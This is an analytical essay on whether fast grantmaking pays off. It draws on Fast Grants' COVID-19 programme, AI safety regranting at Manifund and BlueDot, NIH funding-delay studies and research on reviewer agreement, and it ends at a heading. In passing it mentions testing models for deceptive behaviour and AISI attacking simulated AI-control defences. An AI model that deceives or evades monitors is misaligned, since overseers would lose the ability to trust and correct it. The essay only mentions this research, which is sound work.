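### What the money paid for

The founders' main example is SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test from the Yale School of Public Health. It uses a sterile container instead of a special swab and skips a laboratory step that other tests require. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use on 15 August 2020, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA issues EUA for NBA-funded COVID-19 saliva test* (2020). That was about four months after Fast Grants opened.

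George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020) suggests that Yale's saliva test "might not have been possible" without the grant. This is hard to judge because the test had several other funders. The National Basketball Association and its players' union gave more than $500,000, according to Precision Vaccinations' *NBA and Yale Co-Sponsored Coronavirus Test Scores FDA Authorization* (2020), which is more than the largest grant Fast Grants advertised. Another part of Yale and two donor funds also contributed. The founders of Fast Grants argue that their money came early, when the team couldn't get timely support from its own school. That is plausible, but nobody has published the date of each payment, so it isn't clear how long the team would have waited otherwise. The FDA had also authorised four other saliva tests that year, so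 the grant probably helped to bring a simpler and cheaper test sooner, but saliva testing would have existed without it.

The largest Fast Grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, whose TOGETHER trial tested existing drugs on COVID-19 patients. In October 2021 Mills and colleagues reported that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. Mills told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial and the quick money helped the team start recruiting patients in Brazil.

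The founders paid for several drug trials in the United States and were disappointed that very few took place. The usual cause was delay at university ethics boards, which must approve research on people, and at similar offices. Paying researchers within days didn't help much if they then waited months for permission.

Fast Grants helped some grantees win larger grants. John Bell's group in Ottawa, which makes cancer-fighting viruses, couldn't spend its cancer funding on a COVID-19 vaccine. A Fast Grant paid for early data that led to a major grant from Canada's public health research funder. Maguire's study also won public money later.

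By mid-2021, the founders had counted about 356 papers that credited Fast Grants. They also say the programme's grants to sequencing laboratories helped raise US monitoring of new variants about sixfold around the start of that year. But they acknowledge that the programme didn't change the timeline for vaccines, which were the most important part of the response.

### What recipients told the founders

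In 2021 the founders surveyed the people they had funded. The first two rows of the table are about the grant, and the rest are about science funding in general.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The grant sped up the work by "a few months" | 32% |
| The work would not have happened without the grant | 64% |
| They spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% |
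| They would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely | 78% |
| With that freedom, their research would become more ambitious | 81% |
| With that freedom, they would work outside their usual field | 62% |
| With that freedom, they would pursue more ideas that others think unlikely | 44% |

The founders' article doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, so the 64% figure could be far from the share among all recipients. If the founders asked 260 recipients and half replied, 64% would be about 83 people. The share among all 260 could then be anywhere from 32%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to 82%, if all of them did.

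The survey's larger problem is that it had no comparison group, which a full response would not have fixed. Respondents had to judge what would have happened without the grant, and they were answering a funder they might want to approach again. Nobody surveyed the roughly 5,700 applicants who got nothing, some of whom presumably found money elsewhere and did the work anyway.

The founders' software recorded reviewers' scores, so they could have checked the 64% figure by asking applicants who just missed the cut whether and when their projects went ahead. The figure would be far too high if most of them had started within a few months, and about right if most had dropped the work. This check would have taken little effort, but the founders don't seem to have done it.

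They cautioned that most recipients might well have raised the money eventually. Their estimate of a six-month delay comes from their own judgement, not from the survey. It is close to the wait that applicants had described to Cowen in April 2020, when many expected money from other sources in six months, or four if they were lucky. The delay also helps to explain the 64%. Fast Grants only funded projects that could help within six months, so waiting that long would have made many of them pointless, and a scientist might fairly say that such a project wouldn't have happened.

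The answers on research freedom are about restrictions on how scientists spend money, and a quick funder can be restrictive too, as Fast Grants was in paying only for work on COVID-19. The founders concluded from the 78% that the funding system keeps some of the best scientists from the research they think most valuable. That may be true, but a funder that pays for cancer research has a reason to want cancer research. Scientists who say their work would become more ambitious are describing their plans, so the answers can't show that the results would be better.

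Britain's health department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, ran a rolling call from the end of March to the end of June 2020 and aimed to decide within ten days. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, written by people involved in running the call, reports about 650 applications, 52 awards worth some £46 million, and considerable strain on staff. Technopolis' *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (2023) is an outside assessment of UKRI's COVID-19 funding. It relied partly on investigators' self-reports, as the Fast Grants survey did, but Technopolis also interviewed other experts, tracked publications, assessed value for money and studied six other funders. Fast Grants appears to have had no such evaluation.

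### The critics

Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many efforts to improve science rest on good ideas and intentions "but without good evidence" that they worked. He was pleased that donors were trying new methods and wanted them to be open about the ones that fail. His centre received a Fast Grant, and he is on the board of the Good Science Project, an advocacy group whose biggest donors are Collison and his brother John.

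David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, thought such funding could be useful within limits but doubted that it would change science more broadly. Some scientists told him they saw it as part of the technology industry's fixation on disruption. Others worried about a few rich donors choosing what gets studied.

In 2021, the Fast Grants founders argued for more variety in funding and didn't claim that 48 hours was the right time for every decision. They also credited NIH with funding earlier work that made the vaccines possible. They doubted that more time would have changed their decisions much. They could have tested this by giving a second panel a month to read a random sample of the applications, but without such a test the claim rests on their own confidence.

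The organisers of Fast Grants said they aimed to find promising projects quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness". They expected to help mostly people outside the most prestigious universities, and were surprised when a large fraction of the grants went to the top twenty institutions. They concluded that even leading scientists were short of money, and many of these recipients did have little or no other funding for the work. But reviewers from top universities, who had a few minutes for each application, may also have favoured applicants they knew of, even though the scoring didn't formally count reputation.

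### Which conditions hold for AI safety

Fast Grants' reviewers had an unusually clear question, which was whether a project could help against one disease within six months. AI safety evaluators have no such shared test and disagree about which research helps at all, although many people in the field see advanced AI as an emergency. The Fast Grants founders also say they "picked the most obvious bets", and after three months many of those had funding. In 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving complained of nearly the opposite problem, that nobody had sent a good application for some of the gaps.

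The applicants were also easy to check. Principal investigators have publication records, and they work for universities that have already hired them and can receive the money. Some AI safety applicants are similar, such as the salaried researchers who used Open Philanthropy's short form for computing costs in 2025. Many others are individuals without an employer or founders of new nonprofits, so funders must do the due diligence that Fast Grants could mostly leave to universities.

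AI safety research faces fewer obstacles to a quick start than the COVID-19 research that Fast Grants funded. Fast Grants relied on laboratories that already had staff and equipment, and its clinical trials were still delayed by approvals. Most technical AI safety research needs no ethics review or safety inspection, so someone with access to a model can often start on the day the money arrives.

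Private AI safety funders are as free of public-spending rules as Fast Grants was, but they are still accountable to others. EA Funds' legal host made the Long-Term Future Fund's manager wary of whole categories of grants. Cowen, by contrast, had chaired Mercatus for 22 years and could get things done there. He told Inside Philanthropy that speed was partly a matter of "just deciding to do it", which is easier for the person in charge. The British call suggests that a publicly funded programme can set a ten-day target, at least in an emergency.

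### Imitators in science

In September 2021 a US nonprofit launched Longevity Impetus Grants for research on ageing that other funders were unlikely to support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* gives timelines of a few days to a month for Fast Grants and Impetus. Thistledown also continued to pay quickly and ask for little paperwork.

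Collison and Hsu took a different lesson from the programme. In December 2021 they and others launched the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre in California with $650 million in pledges. Arc gives scientists unrestricted funding for eight years at a time, an approach that follows from the survey answers on freedom. Its scientists rarely have to apply for grants, so the speed of grants hardly matters to them. Mills doubted that large agencies could copy Fast Grants, arguing that it needs leaders who want to disrupt the system.

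### Regranting at Manifund

Within AI safety, Manifund has taken up the idea most directly. One of its staff has said that it emphasises speed because its team had watched Fast Grants and the FTX Future Fund, a quick funder that ended when FTX collapsed, and had been grantees themselves. Since 2023 it has run a regranting programme, giving AI safety experts budgets to give out as they see fit. Most regrantors have other jobs. Manifund (2025) announced budgets of at least $100,000 each for 2025, and the first ten regrantors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joel Becker of METR, which tests AI models.

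Manifund says that "when needed" it can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. This is a best case, and it excludes the time an applicant spends looking for a regrantor or waiting for one to read the proposal. Manifund doesn't publish a time from proposal to decision.

Such a figure would be hard to define, since regrantors don't have to reply to anyone. Unlike the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers, a regrantor with a few hours a month can fund one good project and ignore the rest, so no queue builds up. The disadvantage is that people whose proposals nobody picks up may never learn why.

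According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by the middle of 2026. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, had 146 grants worth $2.0 million, with a median of about $6,500. More than a third were under $5,000, and many of these paid for expenses such as a conference trip or a few weeks of work. Six grants of more than $50,000 made up nearly a third of the money. The largest was $200,000 from Nanda to Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

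Apart Research, which trains people for AI safety work, faced a situation like the emergencies Fast Grants was built for. It posted an appeal warning that its funding would end in June 2025. That month, four regrantors gave it $115,000, of which $100,000 came from Richard Ngo, an independent researcher.

Several newer programmes also promise quick decisions. According to Manifund's *Find funding fast*, Leo Gao started one for unusual ideas the same day he sent Manifund his plan, and soon made ten grants of $10,000. The table lists the others for which Manifund gives decision times.

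| Programme | Grant size | Time to decision | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Fund (Manifund) | Mostly $25,000–150,000 | About a week | Target |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days | Mean |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Usually from $20,000, up to $200,000 | 12 days | Mean |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks | Published estimate |

BlueDot's Rapid Grants, which have a 15-minute form, are the closest match to Fast Grants in method, though the sums are far smaller. The Falcon Fund gave $140,000 to five projects in its first five months, so its one-week target has been little tested. A separate round by grantmaking.ai, a project within Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in summer 2026, an acceptance rate of nearly 6%, which is not much higher than that of Fast Grants.

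Manifund's evidence that quick grants work has some of the same weaknesses as the Fast Grants survey. The main success in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the early grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date.

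The calculation measures how much another funder later gave, and a funder can be wrong about what makes AI safer. It also credits the regrantors with growth that might have happened anyway. Jesse Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), makes the narrower claim that the regrantors gave money before bigger funders did. Testing this claim about speed would require knowing how soon the bigger funders would have paid without them.

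A smaller case is easier to believe. In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who was about to spend the next few weeks applying for jobs. The grant paid for five weeks of research instead. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million and tested Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare. Nobody knows whether Eleos would exist without the grant, but it is fairly clear that Long would have spent those weeks looking for work. Manifund is less excited about the $335,000 its regrantors gave to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

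## When does the speed of a grant matter for alignment research?

Speed matters most when a result will be out of date within a year or two, or when a person or organisation can't carry on without the money. It matters much less for theory, for laboratories with several years of funding, and for academic posts that start in the autumn regardless of when the grant arrives. The best measurements of the effects of delay come from US biomedical research, where laboratories that relied on one grant and waited more than a month for its renewal cut their spending by about half.

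### What a delay costs

Suppose that a research result loses half its usefulness every h months, so that h is its half-life. If the result arrives t months late, the fraction of its value that remains is

2^(−t/h)

A test for dangerous behaviour in this year's AI systems might lose half its value in 12 months, because developers will soon replace those systems. A six-month delay would then leave it with 71% of its value. A mathematical result about what training can guarantee might take five years to lose half its value, so the same delay would leave it with 93%. Both rates are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly alignment research goes out of date.

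The formula also gives a break-even point for slow reviewing. Take a fund that decides in one month and an agency that decides in six, and suppose the research then takes r months. If the average project would be worth F at the fund and A at the agency with no delay at all, the values on arrival are

F × 2^(−(1 + r)/h) and A × 2^(−(6 + r)/h)

The agency gets more from each project than the fund does only if A/F is greater than 2^(5/h). The length of the research cancels out. With a half-life of 12 months, 2^(5/12) is 1.33, so the agency has to pick projects about 33% better than the fund's. With a half-life of five years, they need to be only about 6% better. The last column of the table is for an agency that also has one deadline a year, which makes it eleven months slower on average than a fund that is always open.

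| Half-life | Value left after a six-month delay | Improvement needed if review takes five months longer | Improvement needed if the answer comes eleven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 78% | 256% |
| 12 months | 71% | 33% | 89% |
| 2 years | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| 5 years | 93% | 6% | 14% |

EA Funds expects a few big successes among early projects to make up for many grants that achieve little. For such a funder, picking better projects mostly means funding more successes. If one in 20 of the quick fund's grants succeeds, the agency would need one in 15 to match it at a half-life of 12 months, but only about one in 19 at five years. Reaching one in 15 would be hard for reviewers, who struggle to predict research results.

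The formula assumes that research loses value gradually, but some projects end when their funding runs out. If a project has a 20% chance of ending during the extra five months, the break-even point rises from 2^(5/h) to 2^(5/h)/0.8. For work with a five-year half-life, that raises the improvement needed from 6% to 32%, about the same as for work with a one-year half-life and no risk of collapse. Speed can therefore matter even for research that loses value slowly. Among Fast Grants recipients, twice as many said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant as said it went a few months faster, though that survey had no comparison group.

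Other work has a deadline. Advice on a bill is nearly as useful a month before the vote as a week before, but almost useless the day after. Delay can also help, for example if it lets a team test a better AI system than the one it had planned to test. And if another group is about to run the same experiment, a late grant may make almost no difference, however long the result stays useful.

### Work that can't wait

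Some tests of new AI systems have to fit into a few weeks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models before their release. According to Founders Pledge (2026), which advises entrepreneurs on giving, developers give agencies up to 30 days of early access. A grant applicant could use those 30 days only if the funder decided within a week or two.

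Testers therefore need staff and money before the model arrives. Britain's AISI had both when it tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that the results drew wide attention in the British government and elsewhere. A standing budget helped this work more than a quick grant could have.

Quick grants suit the smaller experiments that outsiders run once a model is public. In BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, the first 77 grants average about $650. Most paid for computing or API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model over the internet. The recipients were testing models, training small ones or repeating published safety research. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* now lists 1,359 grants worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. Someone who needs $500 of credits to finish an experiment loses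 a month of work if the decision takes a month. But BlueDot is more likely to fund people it knows through its courses and the wider field, so a stranger with an equally urgent experiment may need to find another funder.

Policy work often has deadlines that nobody in the field can move. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced AI systems on 2 August 2026, so advice on how to use those powers was most useful before then. In the United States, the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. In spring 2025, it had just submitted fifteen proposals for that year's budget and defence bills, almost the only bills Congress has to pass each year, when its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would close unless it found more money within 30 days.

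The group closed after its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and another group would need many months to build the same relationships. Faster decisions might not have saved it, because its traditional donors had declined to keep funding it and it had hired too quickly. Even so, a fast refusal is useful because it leaves time to look elsewhere. Arkose, a nonprofit that helped experienced machine learning professionals move into AI safety, closed in 2025 after a year of applying to all the major funders in its area and getting little or no feedback.

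Bridge salaries keep a team together between grants. Apart Research's 2025 appeal asked for $954,800 within 21 days, including $691,200 to pay eight staff. In the discussion *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, someone from Apart largely blamed "delayed response timelines" for the last-minute appeal. They also said that a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund had surprised them, and that Apart had expanded on the assumption that its funding would keep growing. Faster answers would have solved only part of the problem. Apart had said it could keep going with fewer staff on $120,000. Manifund's regrantors gave it nearly that much that month, $115,000, but this was only 12% of the year's budget.

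A researcher choosing between jobs has to decide by an employer's deadline. BlueDot offers *Career Transition Grants* to people in this position and asks them whether the money would let them start sooner or work full-time. It has made 84 of these grants, averaging about $63,000. Training programmes create similar deadlines for whole groups. The Long-Term Future Fund wrote in late 2024 that more than two-thirds of each cohort at MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, usually applied to it for money. If a fund takes four months to answer these applicants, it mostly helps the ones who have savings.

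Waiting can also wear people down. One person quoted in *Uncommon career advice* ran out of money while waiting for a decision. By then they had given up without quite realising it, and even if the grant had been approved, they would not have stayed on the project after it ended. A funder would still record a late approval in such a case as a success.

EA Funds argues that whether a new organisation can run a pilot often depends on getting a first $25,000. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 19 Seed Grants for new projects and organisations, worth $1.5 million, with decisions in about four weeks. Longview Philanthropy's private *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025. Longview says it can pay for urgent opportunities and help start new organisations, but it gives no decision times.

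Founders often wait for funding more than once. A founder who needs one grant for a pilot and another after it works can face weeks or months of uncertainty each time. When Lightspeed Grants opened in 2023, Oliver Habryka described donors who each held back to see whether somebody else would pay first.

Funding can take even longer to reach new subjects than new organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund estimated in 2024 that other funders take 6 to 24 months to build up in a new area, if they are interested at all. If a project's value halves with every 12 months of delay, the first projects would lose between 29% and 75% of their value in that time. The fund was asking for donations when it made the estimate, so it had a reason to stress how slow other funders were.

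### Work that can wait

Irving's account of AISI suggests why some research goes out of date more slowly. For risks that already exist, such as people tricking a model into helping with biological weapons, AISI can attack the defences that companies use now. New defences probably make much of that work obsolete. By contrast, experts still disagree about how likely loss of control to AI systems is and how it would happen. When AISI began studying AI control, no developer had defences, so its teams simulated them and attacked the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. A few months' delay at the start would probably have done that research little harm, because there were not yet any real defences to keep up with.

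Theoretical results should stay useful even longer, since a proof doesn't depend on which model is newest. Even so, Coefficient Giving took only 12 days to approve the money for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians. The mathematics could almost certainly have waited another five months, so the quick decision was probably more useful for recruiting Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner with plenty of other things he could work on.

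Anyone who thinks AI systems will become dangerous within a few years will estimate shorter half-lives for all of this work. Even a correct theorem loses most of its value if it arrives after developers have built the system it was meant to make safe. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous therefore also disagree about how much harm a slow review does, even for theory.

Large laboratories with other income can also wait. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, lists a Schmidt Sciences programme offering up to $5 million for research on trustworthy AI, with a deadline of 17 May 2026. Schmidt Sciences had announced no awardees by 1 November, 168 days after the deadline. A university group with other grants can start a three-year project half a year late without losing its team. Manifund advised its 2025 regrantors that a group that has raised more than $1 million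 probably has a fundraising team and should already be known to larger funders.

For academics, a delay in a grant matters mainly when it makes them miss the start of an academic year. Universities can rarely cancel a course once students have enrolled, so academics often start grant-funded work at the beginning of the next academic year, six months or more after the award. The Long-Term Future Fund promised most successful applicants in its 2025 round their money by 30 April. A lecturer who planned to start in September could still have started on time if the money had come in August, as long as the decision came before the department fixed its autumn teaching. A later decision could have delayed the work by a year.

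### Interrupted grants in biomedical research

The clearest evidence on delay comes from renewals of the R01, NIH's standard research grant, which usually runs for four or five years. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used payment records from 31 universities to track laboratories' spending from a year before a grant expired to a year after. Using difference-in-differences, Tham compared the change in spending at laboratories whose grants were renewed within 30 days of expiry with the change at those that waited longer. Every grant was renewed before the end of the fiscal year, so the comparison separates the effect of delay from that of rejection.

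Laboratories with only one R01 spent 52% less than comparable laboratories whose funding was not interrupted, over 16 months starting three months before the grant expired. At the lowest point they were spending 96% less, and they took about nine months after expiry to catch up. Most of the drop was in payments to staff. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady, although they paid somewhat fewer people.

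The gap in spending opened before the old grants ran out. Tham suggests that laboratories with an early promise of renewal may have begun spending the new money in advance, while the others held back. Interrupted laboratories lacked cash and also didn't know when, or whether, the money would come, and Tham couldn't separate the two effects. Universities reacted similarly to uncertainty in 2025. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* describes the University of Pennsylvania freezing hiring across the campus on 10 March, as agencies began to cut science funding.

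*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked the university payments to tax and earnings records to track laboratory staff. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the probability of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, which implies an increase from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of these additional people appear to have left permanently. Earnings fell by about 20%. The study found no such effects in laboratories with several R01s.

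AI safety nonprofits are more like the laboratories with one grant. Apart said that general funding for its kind of work came mostly from three funders, and that other organisations in the field depended just as heavily on a few. Staff at these nonprofits can also find better-paid jobs at AI companies, so a funding gap might push more of them out of independent research than it did in biology, but would probably leave fewer unemployed.

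Neither study shows how much the delays reduced scientific output. Tham's publication estimates were too imprecise to tell whether interrupted laboratories published less. NIH may also have renewed the strongest projects first, which would make delays look more harmful than they are. Since every laboratory in the 2023 study got its renewal, some of the missing spending was only postponed.

*Science under Threat?* (2026) offers limited counterevidence. It compares American academic economists with more and less exposure to federal funding, and finds no significant difference in how many papers they wrote after 2025. But the study is mainly about political influence on what economists write. Economists can also keep working with a salary and a computer, while a biology laboratory has to pay technicians. Alignment research is somewhere between the two, and small projects that need only a laptop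 and some API credits are closer to economics.

The recent disruption at NIH adds a different kind of delay, in which applicants can't tell when a decision will come. Riddle (2026) reported that 205 of 336 funding calls NIH still listed as forthcoming were past their promised dates. One cancer researcher found that NIH had pushed back the review of an application from February. Michael Lauer, who used to run NIH's outside grants, told the *New York Times* that scientists were rewriting applications instead of doing research, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). These reports show that the delays are common, but nobody has measured their effect on research as Tham did for earlier delays.

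Agencies sometimes hold back a renewal in case better projects turn up later in the year. Consistent with the break-even calculation, Tham argues that the resulting disruption could outweigh the gain in quality, especially if the agency isn't good at judging quality.

### Are the next 12 to 18 months special?

EA Funds argued for urgency when it launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. Its argument starts from an estimate in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) that the wealth of AI companies could soon add $37–100 billion a year to what donors want to give. Ransohoff reaches the lower figure by valuing the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $220 billion, the pledges of Anthropic's founders at about $90 billion and its employees' charitable funds at about $60 billion, and assuming donors will want to spend a tenth of the total each year. That lower figure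 is about 37 times the roughly $1 billion a year that Ransohoff attributes to Coefficient Giving.

EA Funds expects much of the early money to be spent on making the AI transition go well, and doubts that the field has enough organisations to use it. An organisation that could spend $20 million well in 2028 probably has to start with a small grant in 2026 or 2027. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately determine whether the field grows large enough in time, and calls it a "plausible argument for front-loading commitments". Five extra months of review would take up 28% to 42% of that period.

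This is mainly an argument for giving more money sooner. A funder could accept it and still take three months over each grant, provided it started now. The argument supports quick decisions most directly for first grants to new organisations. It applies less to a fourth grant to an established laboratory, or to an experiment on a newly released model, which is urgent for other reasons.

The money may also fail to arrive. Ransohoff acknowledges that the AI companies could stumble, that their share sales could be delayed and that donors could be cautious. Fairless (2026), in *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, questions the expected wave of giving but accepts that there are many reasons to believe giving will grow. If the growth is small, some organisations that start now will have no funding for their second year. They may still have done useful work, but the case for hurrying to build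 capacity would have been wrong.

Other critics think money isn't the main limit. Ryan Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives founders less status than researchers, which drives founders away and slows the field's growth. Kidd, who has founded an AI safety organisation, admits the conflict of interest and says the post has "less substantiation than I'd like". A commenter on the post agreed that more people should found organisations but denied that the field's main problem was an inability to grow. The commenter thought the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and came to understand the problems well while running their organisations.

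A shortage of founders is a partial argument for making grants quickly. EA Funds points out that the number of people who try to start something depends on what they must give up to try, and months of uncertain fundraising look bad next to a safe job. Quick answers could therefore persuade more people to try, but they wouldn't give those people experience. The Center for AI Policy and Apart both grew faster than they could sustain, and quicker money might have made that worse. There is also a shortage of grantmakers, so many small new organisations would compete with renewals for grantmakers' time.

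Some research is limited by access to models, which even a grant that arrives in five days doesn't provide. Irving writes that AI companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) or complete access to the inner workings of the most advanced systems. He once thought that most of the important safety work needed such access, but now calls that "a bad take". There turned out to be far more worth doing outside the companies than he had expected.

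Urgency is therefore a good reason to make early grants to people who are ready to start, but a weak reason to speed up every grant. If a funder thinks half-lives of 12 months and five years are equally likely, a review that takes five months longer must pick projects about 18% better to justify the delay. That is a demanding standard, but a careful review of a large grant might meet it.

### If AI agents shorten the research

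AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already do much of the coding and analysis in an experiment. If they speed up research but reviews take as long as before, the wait for money becomes a larger share of the whole project. For example, if agents cut a 12-month project to two months and the review still takes six, the wait grows from a third of the total time to three quarters. If the result also loses half its value every 12 months, the six-month wait reduces that value by about 29%.

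| | 12-month project | 2-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total time spent waiting for money | 33% | 75% |
| Value on arrival with no wait | 50% | 89% |
| Value on arrival after a six-month wait | 35% | 63% |
| Value lost to the wait | 15 points | 26 points |

The wait reduces the value by 29% in both cases, because the length of the research cancels out. A wait that takes up a larger share of the total time doesn't by itself change the break-even point. But the shorter project starts with more value, so the same delay removes nearly twice as much value in absolute terms.

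The effect is larger for a researcher who needs a new grant for every project. Each cycle takes 18 months without agents and eight with them, so research that is six times as fast produces only 2.25 times as many projects. The researcher could apply for the next grant during the current project, but would then have to propose the next project before knowing the current one's results.

Agents may also shorten the half-life. If other groups also work faster, a result goes out of date sooner and someone else is more likely to reach it first. If the half-life falls from 12 months to six, the improvement needed to justify a review that takes five months longer rises from 33% to 78%.

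Some of this would correct itself. A project that AI agents mostly carry out spends more on computing and less on salaries, so it resembles the research-expense requests that Open Philanthropy expected to handle faster in 2025. Funders could also pay for several projects with one grant, as the Arc Institute does by funding scientists for eight years at a time. The researcher would then wait only once, before the first project, and could choose each later project after seeing the results of the previous one.

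## What do faster grant processes give up?

Shortening review by months makes the choice of proposals only modestly worse, because reviewers agree so little about which are best. The larger losses come from other ways funders save time. Some rely on people they already know, publish little about their grants, or let one person fund a project that everyone else would reject. Several of the missing safeguards would take only hours or days to restore.

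### How well reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated NIH's review process and compared 43 reviewers' scores and critiques of the same group of 25 applications. It found no agreement among reviewers about quality. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research in it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

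Panels meet partly to settle such differences. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels fell to −0.05. Each panel's members had persuaded one another, and a different panel would have reached a different view.

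Several studies that found low agreement between reviewers looked only at strong applications, such as the top 18%. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports better agreement across the full range. Similarly, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. So reviewers can probably weed out weak proposals quickly, but they struggle to choose among the good ones.

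*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers every kind of application. It uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. It was 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an application usually received, still below the 0.75 that researchers conventionally call good.

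Spending more time on each review reduced disagreement slightly. Reviewers required to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Outside subject experts disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people differ. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being stricter than others, so training strict reviewers to be more lenient wouldn't remove much of it.

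### Whether scores predict results

Agreement between reviewers matters less if their scores still predict which research will turn out well. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants, which found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This finding has led people to defend peer review.

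Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because NIH now rarely funds anything lower. Within that group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant from the more-cited half was paired with one from the less-cited half, the score ranked the more-cited one as better 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

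Both analyses can be right. Reviewers can tell a strong application from a seriously flawed one, but their ranking of the strong ones does little to predict which will be cited most. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, and the citation data cover only funded projects, so neither analysis can show what the rejected applicants would have done.

A temporary rise in NIH's budget allowed a more direct comparison, because one institute could fund 165 grants that would normally have scored too low, alongside 458 that had met its usual standard. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per dollar.

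### What more reviewing buys

The Norwegian figures give a rough idea of how much a funder gains by asking more people. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a funder can pay for the top-rated fifth of its applications, and merit and reviewers' errors both follow a bell curve. The funded applications will then average about 1.4 × √R standard deviations above the typical application in merit. The table uses r = 0.23, the figure for the Research Council of Norway.

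| Independent reviews per application | Reliability of the average score | Merit of the chosen fifth, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 1.23 |

Two more reviewers after the first add 0.29 standard deviations, and the next eight add only 0.26 in total. All of these figures are probably too high, because they count whatever reviewers agree on as merit, and reviewers can make the same mistake.

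If one standard deviation in project quality is worth as much as the average project, using eleven reviewers instead of three makes the chosen projects about 13% better. To make up for the delay, five extra months of review would need to improve the chosen projects by 33% if the research loses half its value in a year, but by only 6% if it loses half its value in five years. A much more thorough review might therefore be worth the wait for theory, but probably not for a test of this year's models.

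Adding reviewers also doesn't have to add months, because a funder can send a proposal to three people on the same day. Finding reviewers and arranging a meeting takes longer, and the evidence that meetings make decisions more repeatable is weak. This suggests that the Long-Term Future Fund, where most applications had only one manager evaluating them by 2023, would have gained more from a second independent reader than from giving the first one more time. But the fund was short of readers, so getting a second opinion on every application would have lengthened its queue.

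### Trusting one enthusiast

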